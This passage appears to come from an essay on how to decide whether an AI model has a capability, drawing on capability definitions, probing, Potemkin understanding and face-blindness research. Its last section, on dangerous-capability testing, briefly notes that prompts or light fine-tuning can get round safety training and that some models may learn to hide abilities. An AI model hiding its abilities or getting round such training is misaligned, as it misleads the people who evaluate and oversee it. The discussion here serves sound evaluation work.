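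But a system can contain information that it does not use, as Millière and Rathkopf warn. A photograph's file contains every detail that separates the two warblers, but the file does not recognise either bird. A better standard requires that changing the information also changes the answer. Whether a model meets this standard depends on what it would do in other circumstances, so examining the vectors is no longer enough to tell whether the capability is present.

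### Success under suitable conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to say exactly when a model has a capability. They think researchers usually assume that a model can do something if it does so reliably in at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of choosing the next word. This assumption allows for failures caused by a bad prompt, but it also counts successes that it should not. For example, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

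Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with a man called Kevin, who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be worn. In either case, he can get a perfect score without being able to detect forgeries.

They therefore add a condition about trying. A model can do X if there are conditions in which the following holds reliably:

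if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X

"Directed at" does not require the model to have intentions. One test is whether the output changes when a relevant part of the input changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant part does. For addition, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. For the warbler, researchers would first replace the bird with another species, then restore it and change only the background. They would discard the answers that fail this test and measure how often the rest are correct.

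This test works well for prompts that contain the answer, because a VLM that only repeats a name will keep repeating it when the bird changes. But it may also discard the failures that matter most. Suppose a VLM cannot tell the two warblers apart and calls both prothonotary warblers. Its answer doesn't change when the species does, so the test treats it as not trying to identify the species. Discarding such answers would leave mainly the species it can distinguish, and its score would be far too high. Harding and Sharadin do say that the evidence is weaker when few answers remain, and they present the test as only one way to detect trying.

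It is also unclear which prompts to allow. If a prompt included labelled photographs of all 200 species in the Caltech-UCSD collection, a VLM that is good at matching pictures might name most of the birds, and its answers would depend on the photograph in the right way. The definition seems to imply that the VLM could name these birds all along, although the prompt supplied the names.

A model that never tries causes a different problem. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a VLM identify a person. It might still be true that the VLM would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it can identify people. Harding and Sharadin solve this by counting only what a model could achieve through actions that it has some real probability of taking.

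### Components and degrees

Many of these problems are less serious if the answer doesn't have to be yes or no. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a VLM's success at a task in three situations: without help, with correct answers to the steps the task depends on, and with false answers to those steps. For the warbler, the steps might be identifying the colours of the head and wings. Suppose a VLM names 20 percent of birds correctly without help, 70 percent when told the right colours, and 5 percent when told the wrong ones. It can often identify a species when given the right colours, so much of its difficulty is in identifying the colours in the picture.

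*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats ability as a matter of degree, measured by a model's probability of solving a given problem. It sets one threshold below which success is practically impossible and another above which it is reliable, with a wide range in between. If a VLM names a bird correctly in 2 percent of its attempts, it has about a 73 percent chance of naming it correctly at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73). Once both figures are known, there is little left to dispute about whether the VLM "can" name the bird.

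The main objection to this view is that people often need a yes or no, for example to decide whether to release a model. Each score also depends on the prompts and steps the researchers chose, so they still have to decide which conditions are suitable. Still, this is the most accurate of the four views. The others can be seen as different opinions about which score matters.

### Do people with face blindness recognise faces?

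Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, is a good test case because some people who have it respond to familiar faces without knowing whose they are. In 1984 Bauer reported that skin conductance, which rises slightly with emotional arousal, could show that a face was familiar to someone with prosopagnosia. In *Knowledge without awareness* (1985), Tranel and Damasio described two more patients, who had large skin responses to people they used to know but could no longer recognise, and no such responses to strangers.

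A skin response is weak evidence that the brain has identified the person. *Covert Recognition relies on affective valence in developmental prosopagnosia* (Bate and Cook, 2012) links the response to the emotional value of a face in people who have been face-blind all their lives. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* describes four patients with damage near the front of the brain who recognised familiar faces normally, but whose skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones.

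Experiments on learning provide better evidence. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* reports that several patients, including one described by De Haan, Young and Newcombe in 1987, learned to pair faces with names faster when the names were correct. A general feeling of arousal could not explain this, because it would not favour one name over another. The faces can also activate knowledge about the people shown. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* describes a 1992 experiment in which a patient had to decide whether a name belonged to a politician. The patient took longer when the face shown with the name came from the opposite category.

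Many researchers took such results to mean that these patients' system for recognising faces is intact but disconnected from the systems needed for awareness. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, showed that the system need not be intact. They built a simple network that recognised faces, then damaged the parts that processed visual information. The damaged network showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks.

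A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a name comes to mind only if a face activates it to at least 0.5. After the damage, a face activates the right name to 0.3 and each wrong name to 0.1, so no name comes to mind. But the network has to add only 0.2 to learn the true pair, compared with 0.4 for a false pair. Bobes and colleagues (2004) describe explanations of this kind, in which covert recognition comes from the remaining activity in a damaged network. The simulation does not prove that patients' brains work this way.

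In ordinary life, these patients do not recognise faces, although they retain some of the information needed to do so. Experiments can test whether they could recognise faces under suitable conditions. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* tested whether showing a patient several different pictures of a famous person can bring about conscious recognition. Success would show that the patient can recognise that person with help. Measuring the skin response does not help the patient, since only the examiner learns that the face is familiar.

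These patients are best described as having partial recognition. Seeing a face activates some of what they know about the person, but not enough for them to say who it is. Calling this "unconscious recognition" suggests that only awareness is missing, which the evidence does not establish. Likewise, if a probe decodes the right species from the activations of a VLM that gives the wrong name, it does not follow that the VLM recognises the bird and merely fails to name it.

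### Explanation without application

Fluent explanations can make a system seem more capable than it is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write bad haikus, so one good question can expose the mistake.

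They call a set of questions S a *keystone* if a person can answer all of it correctly only by understanding the concept. If f*(x) is the correct verdict on whether x is an example of the concept, and f(x) is the verdict of any person, then

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has *Potemkin understanding* if it gives the correct verdict on everything in S but not on everything outside it. The name comes from the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

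Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time at writing an example of it, and equally often at editing one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't. The models misclassified about 27 percent of examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

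The researchers judged from examples that people who understood a concept would not make these mistakes. They did not measure how often people make them after giving a correct definition. Their judgement is plausible for rhymes, but less so for identifying psychological biases in Reddit posts, where even experts may disagree. Students can also recite a definition they do not understand. To allow for this, the researchers simulated a stricter keystone that also required some correct classifications, and the models' later answers improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model could answer ten further questions. If all ten had to be right, a model with 90 percent accuracy would pass only 35 percent of the time.

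The reasoning behind keystones does not hold for everyone. Many patients with associative agnosia can define an object when they hear its name but fail to recognise it by sight. A good definition therefore predicts that a person can apply the word to what they see, but only if the person's brain is undamaged.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent answers. In one test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then had to say which it was. In another, it wrote questions related to one it had already answered correctly, answered them, sometimes deliberately wrongly, and then graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model contradicted itself, which is half the figure the researchers reported because they doubled theirs.

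| | Judging its own examples | Grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 33 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent, but their two tests gave very different results. Claude had one of the worst scores for judging its own examples and the best of all nine models for grading its own answers, so it is doubtful that both tests measure the same fault. The researchers call the grading figures a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer by mistake. That is true only if every contradiction shows misunderstanding, and some may be slips of the kind that researchers readily forgive in people. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

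#### Writing an answer and choosing one

West and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). We expect a person who writes as well as an expert to understand what they write. West and colleagues proposed that a model whose answers are as good as a person's will still understand them less well than a person would. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 collections of language tasks, and measured understanding partly by whether the model could choose the right answer from several options. In 10 of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern in 7.

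When choosing the best summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right 100 percent of the time if the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19 percent of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. The models also often made mistakes when answering questions about passages they had written. The researchers assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing, but did not test this.

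The image results cannot show a gap between making images and understanding them within a single system, because Midjourney made the images and other models, such as CLIP, had to choose among them or answer questions about them.

Hu and Frank's models did better at choosing than at writing. They suggest that West and colleagues may have found the opposite because their options were difficult. A writer needs to produce only one of many acceptable summaries, while someone choosing between subtle alternatives has to find the flaw in every wrong one. The people in West and colleagues' experiment managed this, so the models lacked something that people have. But the results don't show that the models wrote without any understanding, and neither writing nor choosing is always the fairer test.

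### What depends on the choice

Someone who wants to rely on a VLM needs to know how often it succeeds in the conditions where they will use it. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could do useful work for an auctioneer who sells only vases that he has memorised. Similarly, an app for identifying birds at a garden feeder may need to know only a few dozen species. GPT-4V's higher score would matter to the app's users only if the app asked for the features first. Even if the model can correctly explain how two warblers differ, the app still needs to be tested on photographs of both.

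Success in ordinary use is the wrong measure of a dangerous ability, because people who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to ordinary use. Harding and Sharadin argue that a filter that blocks harmful answers leaves the model's underlying ability in place. They say the same of most safety training, which makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks but no worse at them when it does. Certain prompts can get around the training, and a little further training can undo it, so a refusal is not evidence that the ability is absent.

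Repeated failure is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although they would have to know which attempt had worked. These figures apply only to the testers' prompt, and a better prompt could raise the rate.

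A failed test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same methods reveal that ability in another model that has learned to hide it. Testers should also try any method a determined person could realistically use, including brief fine-tuning. Evidence about a model's components can also help, because no prompt will restore visual detail that the encoder has lost. Harding and Sharadin caution that what a model can do is still a separate question from what people can do with it. A model that cannot create malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to create some.
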